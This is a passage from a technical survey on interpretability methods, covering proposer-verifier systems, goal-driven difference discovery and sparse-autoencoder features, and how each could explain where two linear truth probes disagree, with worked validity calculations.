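D₁ is the collection to be described, and D₀ is the collection for comparison. The proposer, GPT-3, had a context window of 2,048 tokens, so its prompt had room for only five texts from each collection. Five random texts often fail to show the difference if the collections overlap. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model to predict which collection each text came from, and ranked the texts by its confidence. They took GPT-3's examples from the top 5%, the top 20% and all the texts.

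The researchers then prompted GPT-3 to complete a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Without further limits, a typical answer was "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical", which makes two claims, one of them about a whole group. To prevent this, they blocked words such as "group" and cut each answer off at the first comma or full stop. They used ten random sets of texts at each of the three confidence levels and took two answers per set, which gave 60 candidate descriptions.

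The verifier was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, and it compared texts two at a time. For a candidate s, let h_s(x₁, x₀) be 1 if people would say that text x₁ is more s than text x₀, and 0 otherwise. The classification accuracy of s is

CA(s) = E[h_s(x₁, x₀)]

where E is the average over random pairs with x₁ from D₁ and x₀ from D₀. If s is "is more positive", this is the chance that the D₁ text in a random pair is the more positive one.

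Getting people to judge every pair would cost too much, so the system asks UnifiedQA instead. Let Q(s, x₁, x₀) be 1 if the model answers "yes" when asked whether x₁ is more s than x₀, and 0 if it answers "no". The system also asks the question with the two texts swapped, and estimates h_s as

ĥ_s(x₁, x₀) = ½ [Q(s, x₁, x₀) − Q(s, x₀, x₁) + 1]

The score for a pair is 1 if the answers favour x₁, 0 if they favour x₀, and ½ if the model gives the same answer both times. The system averages this score over 400 random pairs for each of the 60 candidates and outputs the five with the highest averages. Comparative descriptions cause no problems here because the verifier always has two texts to compare, but they became a problem when later systems began to judge one text at a time.

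Neither model had been trained for this task, so the researchers made training data. They collected 302 descriptions with GPT-3's help, ranging from wording ("contains the word 'yay' at the end of the sentence") to political views ("supports universal healthcare"). GPT-3 wrote texts to fit each description, and three crowd workers checked whether each text fit. The researchers then trained the proposer to recover a description from five texts that fit it and five that did not, and the verifier to pick which of two texts fit a given description.

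### How well it worked, and what has changed since

The test used 54 datasets, each of which divides texts into two classes and comes with human descriptions of one of them. The researchers rated the best of each system's top five descriptions without knowing which system had written it. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with no extra training and no verifier came close to the human description in 4 cases (7%). Adding the verifier raised this to 17 cases (31%), and also training the proposer raised it to 33 (61%). With the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as the proposer, it rose to 41 (76%). That system's top-ranked description alone was close in 32 cases (59%).

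The system's descriptions were sometimes better than the human ones. Researchers had long used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "objective" class as "is a plot summary of a film" and the "subjective" class as "is a quote from a film review". Zhong and colleagues reread the original paper and found that the dataset's creators had built the classes from exactly those sources. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, the system described the contradicting sentences as containing "a negative statement". Researchers already knew about this flaw, because some models had learned to predict a contradiction whenever "not" or "never" appeared. In both datasets, the feature that separated the texts was different from the one people had named the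 classes after. The worry about truth probes is similar, since a probe may separate texts by some feature other than truth.

All these scores come from models that are now several generations old. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) show how the method has changed in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. To find how two language models behave differently, they collected both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, read each prompt with its two answers and listed the differences. Software grouped similar differences into clusters, and Gemini summarized each cluster as one description. The system discarded any cluster in which fewer than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model. Gemini then judged the remaining descriptions on the same answers, and again on 500 new prompts.

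The proposer now reads all the texts instead of guessing from ten, and clustering finds the patterns. A general-purpose model does this work from prompts alone, without training on hundreds of hand-checked descriptions. Verifiers have become simpler too. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a language model to judge separately whether each text has a property, answering "no" when unsure. A description counts as valid if the shares of texts with the property in the two collections differ by more than one percentage point.

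A modern judge can be fairly accurate when the property is easy to see. Kempf and colleagues found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite uses tables more than the stable version. The judge reported a difference in table use in 11.4% of the new answer pairs, and a search for table symbols showed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. For a property like this, or the presence of the word "not", a text search takes less compute and is more reliable than any judge, as the 2022 study found with hyperlinks in spam messages.

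This method needs two answers to the same prompt, so it does not transfer directly to truth probes. Two probes classify the same statement, which leaves the proposer no second text to compare it with. A researcher could create pairs by matching each statement the probes disagree on with one they agree on, on the same topic and of similar length. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the result would depend on the matching, because the proposer could not find differences in any feature used to match the pairs.

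### Stating a goal

A description can separate two collections of texts perfectly and still be useless. If a teacher compares high-scoring and low-scoring essays to learn what good writing looks like, she learns nothing from being told that the first group "achieves higher scores". To avoid such descriptions, Zhong and colleagues defined a task called D5, the goal-driven discovery of differences between text distributions via language descriptions. The user supplies two collections, A and B, and a goal that explains how the collections came about and what the user wants to learn. The system should return descriptions that are valid and relevant to the goal.

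The validity of a description h is

V(h) = E_{x∼A}[T(h, x)] − E_{x∼B}[T(h, x)]

where T(h, x) is how certain it is, from 0 to 1, that h is true of text x. To measure T, three crowd workers each choose an answer between "Certainly Yes", which counts as 1, and "Certainly No", which counts as 0, and the researchers average the answers. If h is always simply true or false, V is the share of A that fits it minus the share of B that fits it. It is 1 if h fits all of A and none of B, and 0 if it fits both equally often.

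A proposer can easily find something that is true only of the few texts it has read. D5 therefore splits each collection in half. The system uses only the exploration half, and people measure V on the validation half. Human judgments are too expensive to collect for every candidate, so the system first estimates validity on the exploration half with Flan-T5, a smaller language model that the researchers trained on 3,138 human judgments. It then uses a t-test to estimate how often chance would produce a gap at least this large between two collections that do not differ, and discards any description for which this would happen more than one time in a thousand.

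This threshold controls for luck, but passing it does not guarantee a large difference. The collections in the D5 experiments had about 17,000 texts each, so each exploration half had about 8,500. At that size, a description that fits about a third of the texts passes with a gap of only a little over 2 percentage points. Half of the running example from the previous section has only 125 disputed and 375 agreed statements, so the gap there would have to be about 15 points. A nearly worthless description may therefore pass in a large collection, while an important one may fail in a small collection.

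Raters score relevance separately from validity, as 0, 1 or 2. If the goal is to learn about writing style, "write in first person" scores 2, "use the word 'I'" scores 1 because it hints at the style, and "argue for abortion" scores 0. Raters are supposed to assume that the description is valid, so a false description can still score 2. Separate scores make sense because validity is a fact about the texts, while relevance depends on the user.

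To test whether goals help, the researchers first made 300 artificial problems in which the collections differ in two ways. For example, the texts in A might all be in English and mostly about sports, while the texts in B are all in French and mostly about art. If the goal is to find a difference in topic, the correct answer is "is sports-related" and the language is a distractor. The distractor always separates the collections completely, while the correct answer may be true of only 60% or 80% of the texts in A, so a system that ignores the goal will probably report the language.

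With GPT-4 as the proposer, the full system found the correct answer in 27% of these problems. It found 15% without the goal, 8% without the verifier, and 5% without either. The scores are low partly because an answer counted only if another model judged it equivalent to the correct one. When similar answers also count, the full system scores 53% and the version without the goal 43%. On problems the researchers built from real New York Times articles, the full system scored 55% and the version without the goal 28%.

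They then collected 675 real problems in business, the social sciences, the humanities, health and machine learning, containing 4.4 million texts. For 100 of these problems, three of the researchers rated descriptions from an older proposer without knowing which ones came from a prompt that stated a goal. With a goal, 79% of descriptions got the top relevance score and 12% got zero, compared with 52% and 32% without one. The researchers' average rating rose from 1.20 to 1.68 when the prompt stated a goal, but the average from crowd workers who rated the same descriptions rose only from 1.44 to 1.56. The crowd workers' ratings also hardly correlated with the researchers'. Stating a goal may therefore be less useful to people outside the project than it was to the researchers.

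On the real problems, the system produced 3,296 descriptions. The researchers chose 21 that seemed promising for people to check, and kept the 13 that held up. For all 13, the automatic verifier's estimate of validity was higher than the human one, with averages of 0.29 and 0.12. For example, "Mentions lack of legroom", which set apart reviews of Air Canada's budget airline from reviews of Air Canada itself, scored 0.38 with the verifier and 0.16 with people. Some of the gap may come from the human rating scale, since every hesitant answer pulls the average towards the middle. The verifier ranked the descriptions in roughly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.71), so it was more reliable for comparing descriptions than for measuring how valid each one was.

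### What goal to state for two probes

Two of the D5 experiments are close to a comparison of rival probes, because the researchers used them to describe the inputs on which two models differ. In one, they trained one model on MNLI and another on a similar dataset, then compared the MNLI items that only the first model got right with those that only the second got right. The two sets differed in how often a text "has an informal tone", with a human validity of 0.08.

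In the other, two models, Curie (a version of GPT-3) and Tk-Instruct, had to decide whether a short argument supports or undermines a claim. The researchers used only undermining arguments and compared those that only Curie classified correctly with those that only Tk-Instruct did. Since every item had the same true label, each set contained the disagreements in one direction, like one signed half of a disagreement set. The arguments that Curie got wrong more often used "language that is positive or uplifting", with a validity of about 0.12. The researchers suggest that Curie took "undermining" to mean "negative in tone". If a truth probe made a similar mistake, a description like this would be a strong hint of it, but here the researchers had labels for every item and could see which model was wrong.

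D5 has not been tried on truth probes, so I am inferring the following from these experiments. A goal for comparing the disagreement set with the agreement set might read: "Two classifiers disagree on the statements in group A and agree on those in group B. I want to know which features of wording, subject or source are more common in group A. A reader should be able to check each description on one statement without knowing whether the statement is true."

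The last sentence of this goal matters most because the signed halves may differ mainly in truth, as in the running example, and a proposer with broad factual knowledge may well report that difference. On questions that people can't answer, the description would rest only on the proposer's and verifier's judgments of which statements are true, so the researcher would in effect be using a third, untested truth detector to judge the two probes.

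The goal should probably leave out what the researcher suspects about the probes. If she writes that probe B may track what most people believe, the proposer is likely to return a list of popular misconceptions, whether or not they are common in the disagreement set. The verifier should discard the ones that don't fit, but it can't add the descriptions that the proposer missed by focusing on her theory.

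A narrow goal can also exclude the difference that matters. In the artificial D5 problems, the researchers knew they wanted a difference in topic and that the language was a distraction. Someone comparing two probes usually doesn't know in advance whether the relevant difference is in grammar, topic or point of view, so the most striking difference may be the right one. A reasonable compromise is to run the proposer first with a broad goal and then with narrower ones, such as "only differences in whose opinion the statement expresses".

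D5's way of choosing examples also needs a change. To stop the proposer from reporting word counts, D5 picks the examples in each prompt so that no single word appears much more often on one side. With 25 texts from each collection, the difference is limited to about six. In the running example, 24 of 25 typical disputed statements would be negated, compared with about nine of 25 agreed statements. If most of the negations use "not", this rule would remove most of the difference from the prompt, and the proposer might never suggest the correct description.

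*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more detailed prompt whose wording is worth copying. The prompt specifies the kind of answer wanted and gives an example of the wrong kind, such as "refers to pop culture" when the question is what users want to do. It also rules out comparisons and requires descriptions to be "relatively objective", since people disagree about whether a text "is surprising". Descriptions such as "is controversial" or "is obscure" would presumably cause the same problem for statements given to truth probes.

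### Scoring the running example

The two probes in the running example disagree on 250 statements, of which 240 contain a negation, and agree on 750, of which 260 do. The validity of "contains a negation" is therefore

V = 240/250 − 260/750 = 0.960 − 0.347 ≈ 0.61

The same percentages also give the estimated classification accuracy from the 2022 system. Let p be the share of the disagreement set that fits the description and q the share of the agreement set that does, and draw one text from each. With probability p(1 − q), only the disputed text fits, and the pair scores 1. With probability (1 − p)q, only the agreed text fits, and the pair scores 0. Otherwise both fit or neither does, and a verifier that treats them alike gives ½. The average is

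CA = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½(1 + p − q) = (1 + V)/2

For the negation example, the accuracy is (1 + 0.613)/2 ≈ 0.81. A validity of 0 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing, and a validity of 1 corresponds to an accuracy of 1. Because accuracy rises with validity, the two measures always rank yes-or-no descriptions in the same order.

The formula holds only for yes-or-no judgments. With graded ratings, a description can put texts in the right order even when the average ratings are close. "Uses language that is positive or uplifting" had a validity of about 0.12, which the formula would convert to an accuracy of 0.56. But the AUROC of the ratings, which depends only on their order, was 0.67.

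Verifier errors usually lower the measured validity. Suppose a verifier recognizes 90% of negations and mistakes 5% of affirmative statements for negations, with the same error rates in both sets. The measured validity is then the true validity multiplied by 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, so a true validity of 0.61 is measured as 0.52. Errors that are more common in one set than in the other can raise or lower the measured validity. The D5 instructions warn crowd workers about one such error, answering yes to "mentions that the breakfast is good" because the text praises the flight in general.

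Validity is also a poor guide to whether the probes will disagree on a new statement, because it compares percentages within the two sets and ignores the sets' sizes. In the running example, the probes have a 48% chance of disagreeing on a new negated statement. If they disagreed on only 1% of the collection, and the 96% and 35% stayed the same, the validity would still be 0.61, but they would disagree on only about 3% of negated statements. Someone who wants to know when to distrust the probes needs this probability as well as the validity.

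Kempf and colleagues criticise, on similar grounds, scores that combine how often a behaviour appears with how reliably it identifies the right model. A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model gets a combined score of 0.1, and so does one that appears in every case and is right 55% of the time. Validity has the same problem. A description that fits 61% of the disagreement set and none of the agreement set has the same validity as "contains a negation", but it would be a reliable warning that misses many disputed statements, while "contains a negation" catches nearly all of them and gives many false alarms. Reporting both percentages is better than reporting only the gap between them.

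### Several descriptions at once

Two probes may disagree on more than one kind of input, such as negated statements and statements that follow irrelevant text, and a single short description would then leave something out. Choosing the five highest-scoring descriptions doesn't solve this, because they may all mean the same thing. For example, the D5 system proposed two descriptions of one set of airline reviews, and both amounted to complaints about rude staff.

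The simplest remedy is to remove the texts that fit the best description from both sets and start again with the rest. In the running example, removing the negated statements leaves 10 disputed and 490 agreed ones. Ten texts is a small sample, and some may be noise, but they are the only disputed texts that "contains a negation" does not explain.

A list's coverage is the share of the disagreement set that fits at least one description on the list. "Contains a negation" alone covers 96%. A description like "contains a verb" inflates coverage because it fits almost everything, so coverage has to appear next to the share of the agreement set that the list covers. Kempf and colleagues say that their evaluation can't show which differences between two models a method has missed. Someone comparing two probes is in a slightly better position, because she knows every statement in her collection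 on which the probes disagree and can count those that no description fits.

Zhong and colleagues go further in *Explaining Datasets in Words* and fit several descriptions together. For two classes of text, disputed and agreed, their classification model amounts to

log-odds that x is disputed = w₀ + w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x)

where φ_k(x) is 1 if text x fits description k and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight w_k is how much that description raises or lowers the odds. A second description that repeats the first adds almost nothing to the fit, so the method has a reason to look for something new.

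One cannot adjust a sentence a little at a time, as one can a number, so the method first replaces each description with a direction in an embedding space, where a language model has turned each text into a vector. Directions can change gradually, so the computer can search for the ones that best separate the classes. For each direction, the method sorts a sample of texts by their score along it and asks a language model what the high-scoring ones have in common. It keeps the five answers that best match the scores and tries them in the model it is fitting. Finally, it finds the description whose removal would worsen the fit least, searches for a better one to replace it, and repeats this ten times.

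The test used 5,000 news articles in 20 classes, each with its own combination of topic, location and language. F1, which has a maximum of 1, measured how well the recovered descriptions matched the true ones. The method scored 0.73 in full, 0.58 without the repeated replacement, and 0.68 with randomly chosen descriptions instead of directions. Asking a language model directly for descriptions scored 0.51.

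The researchers also used the method to compare two models, a problem much like comparing two rival probes. The data were user prompts that both Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus had answered, and which answer the user preferred. Using three descriptions, they found that Llama did better when a prompt "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question" and worse when it "presents a technical question" or "contains code snippets". The comparison site's operators had reached a similar conclusion by hand. The two "worse" descriptions overlap, and the researchers acknowledge that their method still produces redundant descriptions.

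A weighted sum has a weakness that matters here, because the effects of its descriptions simply add up. Suppose half of the statements in the running example are about translation, and that 230 of the 240 disputed negated statements are too. Suppose the 10 disputed affirmative statements are split evenly between translation and other topics. The scores are then:

| Description | Fits disagreement set | Fits agreement set | Validity | Estimated accuracy |
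|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a negation | 96% | 35% | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Is about translation | 94% | 35% | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Contains a negation and is about translation | 92% | 3% | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The probes disagree on negated statements about translation, but rarely on negated statements about other topics (10 of 250) or affirmative statements about translation (5 of 250). Negation and translation therefore look like two separate sources of disagreement, and a weighted sum would give each a large weight. It can't represent the pattern accurately, since neither feature has much effect alone. The 2022 paper suggested combining descriptions with "and" and "or", and the D5 paper suggested small decision trees whose branches are descriptions. Until someone builds a tool that does this well, a researcher can test combinations of her best few descriptions by hand. Five descriptions make only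 ten pairs, and if the verifier has already judged each description on each text, testing a pair requires no more verifier calls.

The verifier's judgments take the most compute. To cluster 1,024 user prompts, Zhong and colleagues tried about 100 descriptions and had the verifier check each one against every prompt. This took about 100,000 calls to a language model, which is why they chose a small sample. If two probes rarely disagree, a small sample might contain only a handful of disputed statements, so it makes sense to run the probes, which take little compute, on a very large collection first. The verifier can then judge all the disputed statements and only a random sample of the agreed ones. This doesn't bias the validity, which depends only on the percentage of statements in each set that fit the description.

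## Finding differences with sparse autoencoder features

The proposer-and-verifier method depends on a language model proposing the right description and another model checking it on every text. A sparse autoencoder avoids much of this work because it supplies tens of thousands of named properties in advance, and one pass over a text shows which of them are present.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

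A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list. Its encoder turns an activation x into feature values f, one for each direction, and its decoder uses those values to rebuild the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or on to some degree. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a common training loss:

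L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is small when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The second is the sum of the feature values, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ pushes more values to zero but makes the rebuilt activation less accurate. Other SAEs use no penalty and keep only the largest values, setting the rest to zero.

Nobody tells the network which features to learn, but the texts on which a feature is on, or "fires", often share something a person can recognize, such as mentions of dogs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* names a feature by giving a language model ten passages on which the feature fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and ten on which it does not, and asking for a property found only in the first ten. The name is a guess from twenty passages, so it can be wrong about other passages.

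### Comparing two sets of texts

The same researchers used features to describe how two collections of text differ. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A "reader" model processes every text, and the SAE computes the features at each token. The reader doesn't need to be the model that wrote the texts.
2. A text counts as having a feature if the feature fires on at least one token.
3. For each feature, the researchers subtract the share of texts that have it in one collection from the share in the other.
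4. They take up to 200 features with the largest gaps, ignoring gaps below three percentage points, and name them again using examples from the texts at hand.
5. A language model summarizes these features in at most ten descriptions, and another checks each description on every text.

A feature may fail to fire on some texts that have the property it is named for, which usually shrinks the gap, as a verifier's errors do. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire on some of its cases because a more specific feature fires on them instead. For example, a negation feature might fire on "not" but miss "isn't".

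Differences in length can also distort the counts in step 2, which matters for short statements. A longer text has more tokens, so every feature has more chances to fire. If the disputed statements are longer than the agreed ones, hundreds of features may appear more common in them for that reason alone. It is best to match the two sets for length before counting.

The researchers first tested the procedure on collections with known differences. One test compared film descriptions from a single genre with those from other genres, and the other compared ordinary chatbot answers with answers in a particular tone, such as casual or sarcastic. GPT-5 scored each of the top five features as 1 if it matched the known difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 if it was not. The features averaged 0.75 for films and 0.80 for tones. When GPT-5 was instead given both collections and asked for the main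 difference in one sentence, its answers scored 0.90 for films and 0.78 for tones.

Some of the partial scores seem too low. For the "organized" tone, the top feature was "Q/A transition points in educational content", which scored 0.5. The instruction for that tone was to write the answer as a list of questions and answers, so the feature described the change in the text better than the label did. But for musicals, the top feature was about developing a creative scenario, which doesn't help describe the difference.

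The second test compared the answers of language models without knowing in advance how they differed. The researchers compared each of three models with a group of other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. They also compared a model that can process images with the text-only model it came from, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a note saying that it was being evaluated or deployed. For both baselines, a language model listed how the answers to each prompt differed. One baseline then summarized the lists, and the other clustered them.

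The SAE found larger differences on average. For example, Grok-4 offered further help in 46 percentage points more of its answers than the next model did. The SAE's descriptions also passed the final check more often than the baselines' when there were many models to compare, but not when there were two. The token counts were:

| Comparison | SAE | Baseline with summaries | Baseline with clusters |
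|---|---|---|---|
| One model against several others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| Image-capable model against its text-only parent | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| With and without the note | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The SAE method used most of its tokens on the reader model, which has to read each text only once. This would help someone comparing more than two candidate probes. Eight candidates make 28 pairs, each with its own disagreement set, but a text's features are the same for every pair, so only the subtraction, the naming and the final check would need repeating.

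### Whether language models do as well without an SAE

Kempf and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two approaches. Their method without an SAE is the clustering procedure described in the previous section. They also improved the SAE method by giving the reader the prompt along with the answer, since "Yes, you should do it" means different things after different questions. They scored each description on five criteria:

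- Frequency is the share of new answer pairs in which the described behaviour distinguishes the two answers.
- Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the behaviour belongs to the model that the description predicts.
- Interestingness is a rating from 1 to 5, averaged over three language models.
- Abstraction is a similar rating, with 1 for particular tokens and 5 for broad patterns of behaviour.
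- The acceptance rate is the share of descriptions that a judge confirms on the data that produced them.

The two methods had similar results, and each did better on some measures. On two models that other researchers had fine-tuned to behave in a known way, both methods had an average accuracy above 87%. On two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the SAE method was more accurate (72.3% vs. 63.4%). Its descriptions were also slightly more interesting on one fine-tuned model (2.71 vs. 2.24) and had a higher average frequency on the other (61.4% vs. 48.4%), though that sample was small. The method without an SAE usually had a higher acceptance rate, and its descriptions were always more abstract (averages of 3.8 to 4.3 vs. 2.4 to 3.5).

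The two methods can describe the same change at different levels of abstraction. When the newer Gemini version used more tables, one method produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method detected more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the SAE method directly detected that the newer version used more mathematical notation. However, it did not detect that one of the fine-tuned models gave much shorter answers (68 tokens on average, compared with 496), which the other method did. This is predictable, because counting which features fire at least once is a poor way to measure length.

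The second fine-tuned model was supposed to assume that the user is a woman, but neither method found this behaviour. Kempf and colleagues traced the failure to the prompts. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing the assumption, and even on those the model showed it no more often than the original model did. A comparison of two truth probes can fail in the same way if the statements include few of the kind on which the probes disagree.

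They also searched directly for tokens where two models disagree. They scored each token by dividing a measure of the difference between the models' predictions by the models' combined uncertainty, so that confident disagreements scored high, which is also the purpose of the confidence margin for probes. The search found disagreements, but most were about formatting, such as one or two dollar signs around an equation, so selecting confident disagreements does not guarantee interesting ones.

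These results do not contradict the earlier ones much. The SAE had a clear advantage when comparing many models, whereas Kempf and colleagues compared two at a time. Their finding seems the better guide for comparing two probes, but their baseline needs paired answers, which two probes do not supply. The film test is closer in this respect because it compared two unpaired collections, and there GPT-5 did better than the SAE. A researcher should probably try a strong language model on the two sets first, then use the SAE to check for details of wording that the model overlooked.

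### Encoding the text together with two models' scores

The procedures so far divide the texts first and then look for features. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead trains an SAE on the text and the models' performance together, to find narrow kinds of text on which one language model does better than another.

For each word in its context, the researchers took a 768-number embedding from a separate model and appended the probabilities that the two models under comparison gave to that word. An SAE could rebuild this list of 770 numbers quite well while ignoring the last two, so they scaled up the probabilities to make up 70% of the total magnitude. At 90%, many features depended only on the gap in probabilities and had no common meaning, and 60.5% of features never fired, compared with 4.5% at 70%.

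The researchers trained an SAE with 3,000 features on about 80 million words. For each feature, they took up to 50 words on which it fired most strongly. They kept the feature only if the median gap between the two probabilities was above 0.1, or if one probability was typically more than about 2.7 times the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the remaining groups of words and checked the names in a second pass. The researchers then corrected names by hand and discarded groups that made no sense.

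This approach found differences that don't show up in average scores. The chat version of Llama-2-7B predicted the text much worse overall than the base version, but 17 of the 26 features marked text that it predicted better, including one for "were" after "if you". Llama and OLMo models of the same size had almost equal average scores, yet comparing them produced the most features. Two probes with the same accuracy could also differ in many specific ways. Tjuatja and Neubig also tested whether the features predicted what the models write. They checked whether the expected model produced each of eight flagged strings more often, and found a significant difference for six.

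Two probes' scores could replace the two probabilities, though nobody appears to have tried this. Each item would be a statement instead of a word. The researcher would append the two probe scores to an embedding of the statement, dividing each score by its own standard deviation so that neither probe dominates. The SAE would then tend to find groups of statements with similar content and similar pairs of scores.

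The filter would need changing because it selects for gaps that go in one direction. In the first version of the running example, the probes disagree on 240 negated statements. A classifies half of them as true, and B classifies the other half as true. A feature that fires on every negated statement would have a median gap of about zero, so the filter would discard it. A better filter would measure how often the probes disagree on the statements where a feature fires.

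Probe scores add information to an embedding from another model, but not to the activations that the probes read, since each score is just a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Adding them to those activations would only make the SAE put more weight on the two probe directions.

The amount of data is a larger obstacle. A thousand statements are too few to train an SAE with 3,000 features, and few researchers have millions of statements of the kind that probes are meant to judge. Scoring every token would produce more data, but most truth probes are trained only on the last token of a statement, so their scores on other tokens may mean little. Tjuatja and Neubig also found that different random starting weights gave partly different features, and suggested combining the features from several runs. Some features repeated each other, such as four in one comparison that were about references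 to original illustrations in web files.

### Whether the dictionary can name the difference

An existing SAE can reveal only the differences for which it has features. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers hid a few Croatian texts full of emojis in a collection. An SAE for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model helped them find the pattern. A smaller SAE, with about 16,000 features for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, did not, probably because none of its feature names mentioned Croatian. Even the Llama SAE had usable names for only 61,521 of its 65,536 features. The researchers think the company that released it may have removed features related to harmful content. If two probes disagreed mainly on statements about weapons, this SAE might have no named feature for the difference.

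Another concern is that that SAE was trained on chatbot conversations, which are unlike sentences such as "The city of Bhopal is in India". With a larger reader model, features detected the properties in their names more accurately, but only on chat answers similar to the SAE's training data. On biology abstracts and general web text, the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models did about equally well.

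The tendency towards low-level descriptions may matter less for comparing probes than for comparing chatbots, because several properties known to mislead truth probes, such as negation or an irrelevant word at the end of the text, are visible in the wording. An SAE is also good at finding texts that have a property rather than texts that discuss it. In a search for repetitive loops, ordinary embeddings returned a text about a model losing track of a conversation, while the SAE returned texts that repeated themselves. A more abstract difference, such as "states the view of one political party", may be spread over many features, and the summarizing model would have to recognize what they have in common.

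An SAE also makes it easier to test combinations, such as "contains a negation and is about translation", because the record of which features fire on each text also shows where any two fire together. The top 200 features make 19,900 pairs, and many would show a gap by chance, so a verifier would still have to check the best few on new texts.

We should not expect SAE features to capture everything a probe uses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on SAE features and on ordinary activations for 113 classification tasks, then used validation data to choose the best method for each task. When SAE probes were among the options, they were chosen for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also generally did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. Some earlier studies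 found an advantage for SAE features, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that such results depend on the strength of the baseline. These studies test classification, and a feature can still provide a good description without being the best classifier.

### When the reader is also the probed model

If an SAE exists for the model and layer that the probes use, the probed model can also be the reader. Jayabahu's experiments with rival probes used Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which both have public SAEs. The researcher has already computed the activations, so the only extra work is running the SAE.

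Using the probed model's own SAE makes sense because the verdicts of two linear probes depend entirely on that model's activation, so whatever makes them disagree must be in it. A different model might not represent that property, or might represent it in a way that its SAE misses. The probed model's SAE can miss it too, because its reconstruction of the activation is only approximate. A simple check is to run both probes on the reconstructed activations and count the disagreements that remain. If most disappear, the SAE's features don't capture the difference, and no list of feature names for that layer is likely to describe it.

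Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool that does something similar for a single classifier. For each feature, it shows example texts, the relation between the feature's strength and the classifier's predictions, and a table of correct and incorrect predictions on the texts where the feature fires. A researcher without truth labels could replace that table with one comparing A's verdicts with B's. In the running example, the table for a negation feature that fired on all 500 negated statements would show 260 agreements and 120 disagreements in each direction.

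The disadvantage of using the probed model's SAE is that it may contain features for truth, or for whatever the model treats as truth. Such a feature could top the list when the researcher compares the signed halves, and it might be labeled "false statements". On questions that nobody can answer, this would show only that the feature agrees with one of the probes, perhaps because both respond to the same misleading property. A separate reader model is less likely to share the probed model's errors, though two models trained on similar text may have many in common. With either model, a description that requires a judgment of truth should not count.

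Token position also matters, because a probe usually reads the last token, but a negation feature may fire only on the word "not". Counting features at the last token could therefore miss negation even though it strongly affects the probe. It seems best to count features over the whole statement when looking for a description, and to use the last token only for the check on rebuilt activations.

### When the disagreement set is small

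When a researcher searches a large dictionary, many features can appear to differ by chance. Suppose a feature fires on exactly 10% of agreed statements. To keep the probability of any false alarm among 61,521 features at or below 5%, the feature must fire on at least 51 of 250 disputed statements (20%). If there are only 30 disputed statements, it must fire on at least 14 (47%). The three-point threshold from the procedure above is much too low for sets of this size, and a list of 200 features might be mostly noise.

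SAE features also don't seem to make up for a lack of examples. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to be most useful when data were scarce, since the features are supposed to match meaningful concepts. They tried 20 training set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples and found no meaningful average improvement at any size.

A shorter list of features would help a little. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* sometimes keeps only the 500 features whose names are closest to a chosen phrase. If a researcher chose 500 features about grammar before looking at the disagreements, the feature in the example would need to fire on 11 of the 30 disputed statements instead of 14, but the researcher would miss any difference outside grammar. Where possible, it is better to collect more disputed statements first by running the probes on a larger collection.

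## Putting the difference between two probes' directions into words

A researcher with two linear probes for the same layer could subtract one probe's direction from the other's and describe the resulting vector instead of the texts on which the probes disagree. Several tools can now turn a single vector from inside a language model into text. But she first has to decide which vector to describe, and the difference between the probes' weights, though the obvious choice, is probably the wrong one.

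### Weights and patterns

Some of the weights in a probe's direction may only cancel a nuisance, so a large weight on an entry does not mean that the entry changes with truth. Haufe and colleagues made this point in 2014 about linear models of brain recordings. They distinguished a model's weights from its pattern, which is how the data change when the model's score changes. For weights w and activations with covariance matrix Σ,

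pattern = Σw / (variance of the score)

The division changes only the pattern's length, so the calculations below leave it out.

Suppose an activation has two entries, h = (τ + n, n). As before, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and half the statements are true. n measures how formal the wording is. It is unrelated to truth and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The first entry then has variance 5, the second has variance 4, and their covariance is 4.

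Probe A has the weights u = (1, −1). Its score is (τ + n) − n = τ, so it is always right. Someone reading the weights might conclude that true statements have a low second entry. In fact the second entry has nothing to do with truth, and A uses it only to subtract formality from the first. The pattern gets this right:

Σu = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0)

True statements have a higher first entry than false ones and, on average, the same second entry.

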